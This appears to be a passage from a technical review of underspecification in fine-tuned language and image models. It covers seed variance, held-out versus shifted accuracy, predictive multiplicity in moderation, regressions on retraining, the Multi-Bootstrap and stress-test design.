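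Held-out accuracy became more informative when Yang and Park penalized changes to each model's representation during fine-tuning. Models with poor representations could no longer fit the task, and held-out accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%. Its correlation with the same models' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 0.67. This experiment would be easy to repeat on encoders, with HANS as the stress test.

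The strongest evidence for an internal measure comes from the barriers between copies of BERT. A copy's position relative to the two clusters correlated with its accuracy on HANS, with an absolute correlation above 0.65. But an engineer needs many fine-tuned copies to find the clusters and a stress test to learn which cluster is which. For someone with a single model and no stress test, no internal measure in these studies has proved a better general predictor than the held-out score.

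Probes look more successful in Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*. Using three probe scores, the team predicted the GLUE scores of 25 encoders with errors 40% to 80% smaller than those of predictions from random numbers. However, 20 of the 25 were versions of four encoders that the team had deliberately damaged by training them on scrambled text, so the probes may mostly have detected damage. Seven probing tasks and 12 layers also give about 95,000 ways to choose three scores, so the success of the best choice for 25 models will be partly due to luck. Zhu and colleagues predicted held-out scores from a single seed, and such scores are weak evidence of how a model behaves on a stress test.

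A probe result is weak evidence on its own because a model can contain information without using it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) points out that models known to represent linguistic features sometimes still adopt shallow rules in fine-tuning. The result also depends on which vectors the probe reads. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020), fine-tuning on CoLA seemed to make encoders better at detecting swapped words when the probe read the start token's vector. The gain was negligible when the probe read the average of all token vectors, so fine-tuning may only have moved the information.

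Comparing how easily probes extract the shortcut and the intended feature can help explain which one a fine-tuned model uses. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence from how easily a probe extracts it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) similarly says that the relative ease of extracting the two features affects how much data a model needs before it relies on the intended one. This could explain why BERT usually relies on lexical overlap, since MNLI has so few counterexamples. But it cannot explain why one fine-tuned copy of BERT scores 5% on HANS pairs that test for this shortcut and another scores 55%, because all hundred copies started from the same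 encoder and a probe taken before fine-tuning gives the same result for each.

A stronger test changes the information inside the model and checks whether the answer changes too. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with text generators in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The team found the part of the representation carrying an intermediate result, moved it from a new question into an old one, and checked whether the model then gave the new question's answer. If it did, that was a sign that the model had answered the new question correctly. On shifted questions, this method predicted correctness better than ordinary probes or the model's own confidence. However, it requires researchers to know the intermediate steps in advance. Huang and colleagues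 also used it to predict individual answers, so it remains open whether it could pick the better of two copies of BERT.

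## Comparisons across published models and applied classifiers

Researchers have also compared large collections of models that differ in design, size, training data and settings at once. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a random seed, but they cover thousands of models and many kinds of shifted data. They provide the strongest evidence against the underspecification argument, because in many of them a model's held-out accuracy predicts its accuracy on shifted data very well.

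### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 image models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a held-out test against its accuracy on a shifted one, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that 84% and 98% are about as far apart as 50% and 84%. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on small photographs and tested on newly collected ones, the line explained 99.7% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.997$). For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing the hyperparameters, training length or amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

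Miller's group offers a partial explanation in the form of a theorem about two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, each scattered evenly around its own centre with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the scatter by $\gamma$, then moves the centres by $\beta$ in a random direction. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the stretching function, any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

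$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out accuracy})\,\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly parallel to any given decision boundary. The guarantee fails if someone who knows the models chooses the direction. D'Amour's random-feature theorem relied on a shift of that kind, constructed against one model. HANS falls between these two cases, since McCoy's team designed it around shortcuts they expected models to use.

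The broadest evidence from language comes from *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, in which Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They trained nearly all of them on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, and tested them on 15 other datasets from sources such as Amazon reviews, news articles and medical papers. Most models did worse on the other datasets, but the fully fine-tuned ones again lay close to one line. Neither the type of model nor two training methods designed to improve robustness visibly changed this pattern.

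Models that had learned less from SQuAD lay above the trend line, meaning they did better on the other datasets than their SQuAD scores predicted. The best generative model that saw examples only in its prompt matched the best fine-tuned model on the other datasets, although it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. An engineer who compared the two by SQuAD score alone would underestimate how well the prompted model does elsewhere. This advantage shrank when Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16. Their main comparison averaged scores over all 15 datasets, which could hide a model's gains on one dataset and losses on another.

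*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracy on new data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original test data, the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other shows a linear relationship too. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so engineers can use it to estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled texts, provided the linear relationship holds for those texts.

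### A strong correlation that says nothing about equals

A line through many different models can be nearly useless for choosing between equally accurate ones. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes three encoders four times each and gets these invented accuracies:

| Encoder | Test | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Held-out | 69.5% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Small | Shifted | 47% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
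| Medium | Held-out | 79.5% | 79.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Medium | Shifted | 57% | 63% | 57% | 63% |
| Large | Held-out | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Large | Shifted | 67% | 73% | 67% | 73% |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.94 across all twelve models but exactly zero among the four copies of any one encoder. The held-out score correctly predicts that the large encoder will do better than the small one on the other test, but not that copy 4 of the large encoder will beat copy 3 by six points.

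If the encoders' averages lie on a line and the copies of each have almost the same held-out score, then

$$R^2 \approx \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the encoders' average accuracies on the shifted test and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among copies of the same encoder. In the table these are 66.7 and 9, which gives 0.88, the square of 0.94. Adding a very weak encoder to the comparison would increase $V_{\text{between}}$ and strengthen the correlation, although the copies would be no more alike than before.

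Among BERT and RoBERTa models, MNLI accuracy correlates with HANS accuracy when different encoders are compared, but hardly at all among copies of the same encoder. The correlation is 0.91 across the ten-run averages that Zhou, Nie and colleagues published for four encoders, though this is a rough figure because there are only four points. Among the hundred copies of BERT-large that D'Amour and colleagues studied, the rank correlation was 0.07.

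Miller's $R^2$ of 0.997 leaves only 0.3% of the variance for everything that held-out accuracy doesn't explain, including the seed. If the models' accuracies on the new photographs had a standard deviation of 10 points, their deviations from the line would have a standard deviation of about half a point. Equally accurate models therefore do not diverge on every shifted test, and an engineer whose users' texts differ from the training data in an ordinary way may be quite safe choosing a model by its held-out score. The HANS experiments concern a different kind of shift, one that makes rare disagreement cases common.

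### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions, most clearly in detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the held-out test scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained large when the group averaged each type of model over ten runs, so the seed can't be the only cause. Another possible cause is that images from one hospital resemble each other. When the group built an artificial test from many altered copies of a few photographs, accuracy on shifted data varied more. Zhou, Nie and colleagues had also attributed the instability on HANS to similarity between examples.

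In language, the pattern depends on the task. *GLUE-X* (2022) evaluates GLUE-trained models on data from other sources. Overall, scores on the GLUE data and the other data are linearly related, but the correlation within individual tasks varies. It is clear for STS-B and QNLI but extremely weak for MRPC and QQP, which both test whether two texts mean the same thing. PAWS had already shown that models trained on QQP use word overlap as a shortcut.

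Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found negative correlations on several real-world datasets, where models with higher held-out accuracy did worse under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. They prove that these conditions can force linear classifiers to have a large error on shifted data. A model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, may have to rely on irrelevant features, which can increase its error when the data change.

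A correlation with accuracy can also change direction as accuracy rises. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 image models by how well various methods can use each one to detect inputs unlike its training data, which is a different ability from classifying those inputs correctly. More accurate models tended to do better up to the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard image network (rank correlation 0.38). Above that point, the correlation was −0.08. A single correlation for all the models hid this change. Engineers choose among the most accurate models, where accuracy was barely related to detection performance.

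Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenge the line most directly in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 710 text models, mostly encoders such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, to recognize toxic comments in CivilComments. Accuracy on the full shifted test of 52,823 comments had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out accuracy. They then searched for a large subset of those comments with the lowest possible correlation, and found one of 25,000 where it was −0.96. On nearly half of the test, then, the models with better held-out scores did worse.

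An optimizer that can choose any 25,000 comments will find an unfavourable set, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the comments using some of the models and calculated the correlation on others. The pattern is therefore real for models of these kinds, but the correlation doesn't measure how many points of accuracy the better models lose or prove that they use a shortcut. Most comments in the dataset are not toxic, so a model that predicts "not toxic" more often can gain accuracy overall while missing more of the toxic comments. A subset with many toxic comments would then produce a negative correlation by itself. In a parallel experiment on chest X-rays, the share of each label was about the same in the subset as in the full set, which makes that explanation much less likely there.

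The same results show the pattern from the invented table in real data. On random samples of 2,500 comments, the ordinary correlation with held-out accuracy was 0.93, but the rank correlation, which depends only on the models' order, was −0.01. Such a gap arises when most models have nearly the same accuracy and a few much worse ones keep the ordinary correlation high. With 2,500 comments, test noise scrambled the order of the similar models. On the full test the rank correlation rose to 0.90, so the models that did better on the held-out test were in fact better on average, though it took a very large test to show this.

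Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks cannot show whether a model has avoided shortcuts. They derive conditions under which a shifted test can reliably detect dependence on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the original and shifted distributions should not have a strong positive correlation when those conditions hold. Most popular benchmarks do have one. If they are right, the correlation partly reflects which tests researchers have built, though it would still be useful to anyone whose own data resemble those tests.

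### Ambiguity and discrepancy

A company that runs a classifier also has to care about individual decisions, which averages don't describe. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) introduced two measures for a set of about equally accurate models. Ambiguity, as Apicella and colleagues define it in their experiments, is the share of cases on which at least two of the models give different answers. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the company replaced its current model with another from the set.

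Suppose three models classify ten posts as toxic or not:

| Post | Correct label | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| 2 | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 3 | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| 4 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| 5 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| 6 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
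| 7 to 10 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |

Each model is right on eight posts. They disagree on posts 1 to 5, so the ambiguity is 50%. If the company now uses model A, switching to B would change two answers (posts 2 and 3) and switching to C would change four (posts 1, 2, 4 and 5), so the discrepancy is 40%.

With two labels, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy can't exceed twice the error rate when all the models are equally accurate. Ambiguity has no such limit, because each additional model can disagree with the others on new cases. Among McCoy's hundred copies of BERT, two copies disagreed on 6.9% of the MNLI pairs on average. But all hundred were right on only 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526, so the ambiguity was at least 28%. It could be as high as 34%, since copies that are all wrong may still give different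 wrong labels. An ambiguity figure therefore means little unless the researchers say how many models they trained.

### Moderation and group fairness

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, studied this problem in language models that detect toxic content. Models that performed equally well on average gave conflicting labels to the same posts, and changing only the random seed could cause this. They also examined whether the conflicts affected some social groups more than others, and compared them with posts on which human annotators clearly agreed. Conflicting labels may reflect an unclear rule when people also disagree about a post, but when people agree and the models don't, whether the post stays up depends partly on which training run the company deployed.

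One remedy is to train several models and send the posts they disagree on to human reviewers. In the ten-post example, this would catch every error, but reviewers would have to check half of the posts. A majority vote without reviewers would get every post right except post 1. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested a more refined rule on fine-tuned language models. It considers how decisively the models vote and how much each model's answer changes when the text's embedding changes slightly. Using several models instead of one greatly reduced the number of wrong answers that nobody reviewed and moderately increased the number of reviews. Banerjee and colleagues warn, however, that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness.

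Models may also give the same answer for different reasons. Apicella and colleagues took pairs of networks that had made the same prediction and compared the input features that seemed most important to that prediction. On tabular data, these features usually overlapped least between networks with different initial weights. If a company uses feature-importance methods to explain its decisions, a user could get the same decision from two models but a different explanation. However, these methods measure how features are associated with a prediction and do not establish what caused it.

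Measures of fairness between groups vary with the seed as well. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* that the performance gap between groups varied so much between training runs that a single run was an unreliable basis for judging fairness. They traced the variation to groups with few training examples, whose predictions change a lot during training, and found that the order of the examples mattered more than the other sources of randomness. Changing the order for a single epoch shifted accuracy between groups with almost no effect on overall performance.

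Small groups also have few test examples, which adds noise. If copies of BERT varied on a group with 200 test examples as they do on MNLI, luck on individual examples could give the group's accuracy a standard deviation of up to $\sqrt{0.0345/200}$, or 1.3 points. The best and worst of a hundred copies could then differ by more than six points on this group by chance. A developer who trained many copies and reported the one with the smallest gap would be selecting partly for luck, and an auditor who saw only that copy could not tell.

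### Updates that break correct answers

When a company retrains a classifier, the new version usually gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. Engineers call these regressions or negative flips. On a task with two labels, if the versions disagree on a share $d$ of cases and the new one is more accurate by $g$, the share of negative flips is

$$\frac{d - g}{2}$$

If a new model is 1 percentage point more accurate and changes 4% of the answers, it corrects 2.5% of them and introduces errors in 1.5%. A user whose answer is among the 1.5% sees only the new error.

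The agreement figures that Zhou, Savova and Wang published for RoBERTa-large can be used to estimate how many regressions to expect from changing only the seed. The expected share of cases that one model gets right and its replacement gets wrong is the two models' average accuracy minus the share of cases both get right.

| Task | Average accuracy | Right before, wrong after retraining |
|---|---|---|
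| QNLI | 94.5% | 1.6% |
| QQP | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| BoolQ | 85.1% | 2.6% |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense in two sentences?) | 68.4% | 10.5% |

On WiC, retraining with a new seed would make about 15% of the previously correct answers wrong, with no average change in accuracy. Switching to a different encoder would probably change more answers. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) measured negative flips, which are correct answers that become wrong after an update, and found them throughout the GLUE tasks when language models were updated. Combining several models and training the new model to imitate the old one each reduced them.

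The number of negative flips in a real update doesn't show what caused them, since the company may have changed the encoder, the data and the seed together. Retraining the old version with a new seed would show how many flips occur from changing the seed alone, and only flips beyond that number would be evidence against the new design.

### How researchers use seeds

Engineers learn most of what they know about a published method from the scores in a paper, and many papers don't show how much those scores would vary. In *We Need to Talk About Random Seeds*, Bethard (2022) examined 85 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. According to a summary by Zhou and colleagues, more than half of the papers used seeds in a risky way, and 24 used a single fixed seed.

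A fixed seed lets other people repeat a run, but it doesn't make the result representative. Suppose two methods are equally good and each paper reports one run of BERT-base. With a standard deviation of 0.24 points between runs on MNLI, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $0.24\sqrt{2}$, or 0.34 points, so one comparison in twenty would show a gap of more than about 0.7 points. For the overall HANS score, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the corresponding gap is about 4 points. Giving both methods the same seed doesn't solve the problem, because a seed that suits one method need not suit the other. Zhou and colleagues compared 42, which some researchers believe is a particularly good seed, with four others on 13 tasks and found no seed that was consistently better.

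Bethard's figure of more than half includes both papers that trained only one model and papers that compared two methods using runs that differ only in the seed. Bethard considers such comparisons risky, although many researchers would regard them as good practice. Part of the reason for caution is that these runs leave out the variation from hyperparameters and, for encoders, from pretraining. The uses that Bethard considers safe include measuring how sensitive a method is to the seed, building ensembles, and tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter. However, Jordan found almost no benefit from tuning the seed for BERT-base on MRPC.

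The survey covered how papers reported their results but did not test whether those results hold up. A method may be as good as its paper claimed even if the paper reported only one seed. Some recent encoder papers report results from five or ten fine-tuning seeds, but developers still usually pretrain each design only once.

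## Designing an evaluation when many models pass the same test

Claims about a single trained model need different evidence from claims about the procedure that produced it. Sellam and colleagues call the trained model an artifact to distinguish it from the procedure. An engineer deploying a fine-tuned encoder needs to know how that particular artifact behaves, while a researcher who has invented a pretraining method needs to know how the models it produces usually behave.

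### One model or a training procedure

An engineer evaluating one fixed model can test it directly, and it doesn't matter how other seeds would have turned out. A researcher evaluating a training method has to train with several seeds, because one good result could come from luck rather than the method. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat each stress-test result as a statement about one set of weights. For example, the first HANS study found that one copy of BERT got every subject-object swap wrong, and it took tests of a hundred later copies to show that this was not true of BERT in general.

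Published error bars often describe one model even when the claim is about a method. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports three training runs of the same method that scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a mathematics test. Retesting a single model with newly sampled answers typically moved its score by about 0.006 on the larger tests. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that retraining an image generator moved its score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model.

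A larger test set doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a team trains each of two methods once. According to Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, the variance of the difference in their scores is then

$$SE_{\text{test}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

where $SE_{\text{test}}$ is the error from the finite test set, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds. Only $SE_{\text{test}}$ shrinks as the test set grows. If both seed deviations are 1 point, a 1-point lead has about a 24% chance of favouring the worse method even on an unlimited test set. In simulations of medical imaging studies, the team found that a convincing lead had to exceed about 3 points. That may be too strict, because the 1-point figure comes from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, where some of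 the variation between seeds is luck on individual cases.

Researchers can also establish which method is better on average without learning which of two particular models is better. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares compression methods using five seeds each. In five of its eight comparisons, the winning method depended on the seed. In three of those five, the averages still kept the same ranking in more than 95% of resamples. An engineer choosing between two finished models should therefore test both, even if one method is known to be better on average.

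### The Multi-Bootstrap

Researchers who make a claim about a procedure have to allow for two kinds of luck, in the seeds they used and in the items their test includes. Sellam's team devised the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both. A bootstrap estimates how much a result could vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. With $n_s$ pretrained encoders and $n_x$ test items, the procedure is:

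1. Draw $n_s$ encoders at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw $n_x$ test items in the same way.
3. Average the scores of these encoders on these items.
4. Repeat many times (the team used 1,000 repetitions) and see how widely the averages vary.

Here is an invented example with three encoders and four items, where 1 means a correct answer:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
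|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoder B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoder C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall accuracy is 50%. Suppose the software draws encoders A, A and C, and items 1, 2, 2 and 4. A gets three of those four right and C gets one, so the average is (75 + 75 + 25)/3, or 58%. If it draws B, C and C with each item once, the average is 33%. When a team has fine-tuned each encoder several times, it first averages the results for each encoder, because fine-tuning runs that share a pretraining run are not independent.

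The variance of the overall average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{n_x}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\sigma_x$ the standard deviation between items. Adding items leaves the error from the seeds unchanged, and adding seeds leaves the error from the items unchanged.

Sellam's team proved that the bootstrap gives the right error when there are many seeds and many items. It works poorly with few seeds because there are few distinct resamples, only ten for three seeds and 126 for five. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026) uses three seeds and treats its intervals across seeds as only descriptive. A 95% interval from three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

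To compare two procedures, researchers use a paired or an unpaired form. In the paired form, each model in one group derives from a model in the other, as when a team gives 25 encoders the same extra training. Every draw uses the same encoders and items for both groups, so whatever makes an encoder unusual both before and after the training largely cancels out. The unpaired form suits models from separate pretraining runs, such as models of two different designs. Each draw uses the same items for both groups but picks each group's encoders independently. In both forms, the p-value is the share of draws in which the difference goes against the claim.

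### A bias reduction in paired and unpaired form

Sellam's team used both forms to test a remedy for gender bias in the pronoun task described earlier. The bias score is again the correlation with US labour statistics across 60 occupations. The team randomly swapped gendered pronouns in the pretraining text to weaken their association with words such as "doctor" and "nurse". It then trained the 25 MultiBERTs on this text for another 50,000 steps, and pretrained 25 new encoders on it from scratch for two million steps.

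| Comparison | What the team resampled | Average bias scores | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original against extra training (paired) | Seeds and occupations | 0.423 and 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| Extra training against new encoders (unpaired) | Seeds and occupations | 0.256 and 0.192 | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Extra training against new encoders (unpaired) | Seeds only | 0.264 and 0.194 | −0.070 | 0.005 |
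| Extra training against new encoders (unpaired) | Occupations only | 0.259 and 0.193 | −0.067 | 0.053 |

The extra training clearly reduced bias on average, and accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.6% to 62.3% (p = 0.210). The original encoders' bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the team could not have told a real effect from luck by testing only one encoder. The extra training helped most encoders but not all, and bias scores afterwards still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. An engineer who applies it to one encoder therefore has to measure that encoder's bias again.

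It is unclear whether pretraining from scratch reduces bias any further. Resampling only the seeds would suggest a clear improvement, and resampling only the occupations would suggest a borderline one. When both are resampled, the difference could easily be due to chance. The new encoders also differed in having at most 20 hidden words per sequence instead of 80.

If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the p-values also imply a standard error of about 0.027 from the seeds, 0.041 from the occupations and 0.057 from both together. Even with unlimited pretraining runs, the error from the occupations would remain, and p would stay near 0.05. Adding occupations to the test would help more and take far less compute. Each pretraining run takes 1,728 chip-hours, so the 25 new encoders needed about 43,000. The extra training needed only about a fortieth of that, and it is the remedy supported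 by clear evidence.

### How many seeds and test items to use

Test items contributed more error than seeds in that comparison, but sometimes seeds contribute more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned text generators to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training recipes, they retrained one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They estimated that the variation from training was roughly twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 points on 1,000 questions.

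Three runs are too few to establish that ratio. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for its true value is 2.3 to 28 points. Most of the spread comes from one bad run, in which the model omitted the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) found nearly the opposite for a fine-tuned encoder. With all the training data, four seeds scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, while the sampling error of a single run on the 1,065 test items was about 1 point. With a fifth of the data, the seeds' standard deviation rose to 1.59 points, slightly more than the sampling error of 1.23. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) retrained a sentence encoder for Latin with three seeds and found that seed variation and sampling error were about equal. Researchers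 therefore need to measure both on their own task before deciding whether to add seeds or test items.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculated how many seeds they would have needed. If runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a 90% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ at the 5% level requires about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds for each method. The table applies this formula to their results and to the standard deviations that earlier experiments found for BERT-base.

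| Score | Standard deviation between seeds | Difference to detect | Seeds per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 points | 0.5 points | 5 |
| HANS, overall | 1.5 points | 2 points | 12 |
| HANS, subject-object swap | 17 points | 10 points | 61 |
| Greek reasoning | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 11 |
| Greek reasoning | 4.4 points | 3.2 points | 40 |

Very large effects need few seeds. For example, models reasoned in Greek in all three runs, which the original models never did in 1,000 attempts. When two models perform similarly, their ranking can remain uncertain even after many runs. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* fine-tuned two encoders 1,000 times each on samples of 3,000 reviews to establish which was better. Comparing averages over 20 runs reproduced that ranking in 56% of attempts, and comparing single runs did so in 24%, with ties counted as failures.

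Researchers who use the MultiBERTs can save some computation by fine-tuning each encoder only once. Knopov and Shvai compared the variance of 25 models fine-tuned this way with that of the full set of 125, which has five fine-tuning runs per encoder. The two variances were within 20% of each other on RTE, SST-2 and MNLI. These are all held-out tests, so one run per encoder may not be reliable for stress tests.

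### Turning requirements into stress tests

A team needs a test of the behaviour it cares about, however many seeds it uses. D'Amour's team recommends starting from a contract, an explicit, falsifiable statement of how the model should behave. They favour building tests for each application over adopting standard benchmarks, because even similar applications can have different requirements.

For example, the team studied a model that uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours in advance. Doctors may want its predictions to depend on the patient's body and not on hospital routine. But staff order extra blood tests at unusual hours for patients who need close monitoring, so a model can use the timing of a test as a shortcut. To check for this, the team shifted the time of day in patients' records. In a harsher version, it also removed blood tests not directly relevant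 to the diagnosis.

Fifteen models with similar held-out scores did worse on the altered records, and their scores spread further apart. In two models that differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or times in one model than in the other. The test is imperfect because kidney function varies over the day and the removed blood tests contain some medical information.

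A company that uses an encoder to sort messages about car accidents might write its requirements like this:

| Requirement | Stress test | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model works equally well for people writing in a second language | Stratified: score their messages separately | The gap exceeds an agreed limit |
| Typing errors rarely change the result | Shifted: add common errors to real messages | Accuracy falls by more than an agreed limit |
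| The label depends on who hit whom | Contrastive: "The van hit my car" and "My car hit the van" | Both messages get the same label |

The company should set the limits before it sees any results, and check that people agree on the right answers, because written requirements can be ambiguous. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three language models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. One judge found problems in 48.1% of the responses, and the others in 35.5% and 36.5%. Their agreement was only 0.42 (Fleiss' kappa). Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights.

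The rarer the failures the company wants to catch, the larger the test should be. If a model fails on a share $\rho$ of some kind of input, a random sample of about $3/\rho$ such inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. For a failure rate of 1%, that means about 300 inputs. Sentences built from one template, like those in HANS, provide much less evidence than the same number of randomly sampled inputs.

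### Finding inputs that separate two models

Engineers can also search for inputs on which two equally accurate models disagree. In the earlier example, model A follows the lexical overlap rule and model B follows the grammar. Both correctly answer that "The doctor paid the actor" entails itself. If an engineer changes the hypothesis to "The actor paid the doctor", A still answers "entailment" and B does not. A person can then judge which model is right.

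Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, developed this idea into a systematic procedure. It begins with a set of candidate explanations of how a system works, all consistent with the observed data, and assigns a cost to each permitted change to the input. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the cheapest change for which two remaining candidates predict different answers.
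2. Make the change and observe the system's actual answer.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted something else.
4. Repeat until no change within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the original candidates included the true explanation, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the system's output for every permitted change within the limit. Testing on ordinary data can't guarantee this when the data lacks the inputs that would separate the candidates.

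The team tested the procedure on networks that read three handwritten digits. One digit determines which of the other two to look at, and the label indicates whether that digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so colour predicted the label as well as shape did. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. But when the team edited a single digit, the networks gave the wrong answer, judged by the digit's shape, 26% of the time.

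The team then audited 18 specially built networks. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 changes per image and about an eighth of the total effort of trying changes at random. The guarantee was correct whenever the true explanation was among the candidates.

When the true explanation is missing from the candidates, the guarantee can be false with no warning. Three of the networks had a hidden second pathway that no candidate included. Under the larger resource limit, 97% of the audits that could also change the networks' internal values ended in a false guarantee. Trying 20 more randomly chosen changes exposed 69% of these false guarantees. An evaluation should therefore include some random inputs alongside the targeted ones.

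The full procedure isn't ready for encoders like BERT. It requires a manageable set of candidate explanations, which was easier to get in the experiments because those networks stored their information about each digit in a single unit. But any company can compare two finished encoders on its own unlabelled messages. If the encoders disagree on 7% of 10,000 messages, the company needs to label only those 700 to find out which is more accurate, because the rest affect both scores equally.

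### What a passed stress test leaves open

A model that passes one stress test may still fail another. D'Amour's team found weak correlations between tests, and measurement noise doesn't fully explain them. Each test based on altered MNLI sentences had two versions, one using the training genres and one using other genres. The two versions had a rank correlation of 0.8 for antonyms and for spelling errors, so these tests measure a stable property of each model. The length-mismatch test looks less reliable, since its two versions had a correlation of only 0.3. Evaluators therefore need a separate test for each requirement, and an average across tests could hide a serious failure.

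Even a long list of tests covers only the requirements somebody thought of. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to organize a user's social life. It learns to book restaurants, which the user had always wanted, and keeps booking them during the pandemic, when the user would prefer a video call. The developers had little reason to test for a pandemic because none occurred during training. Companies can reduce this risk by regularly checking a random sample of real inputs after deployment, though users will encounter some failures before the companies find them.

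A test also becomes less informative when developers use it to choose a model. Suppose 20 copies of an encoder would each get 50% right in the long run, and a team tests them on 100 independent items. The best copy will typically score about 59%, purely by luck. The team has to test the chosen copy on new items to get a fair estimate of its accuracy.

Training a model on examples like those in the test weakens the test further, because the model may learn the templates without learning the intended rule. To find out whether a model trained on HANS-like sentences has learned the grammar, evaluators need to test it on sentences with different structures and vocabulary, and keep those sentences out of the training data.

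### Choosing among the remedies

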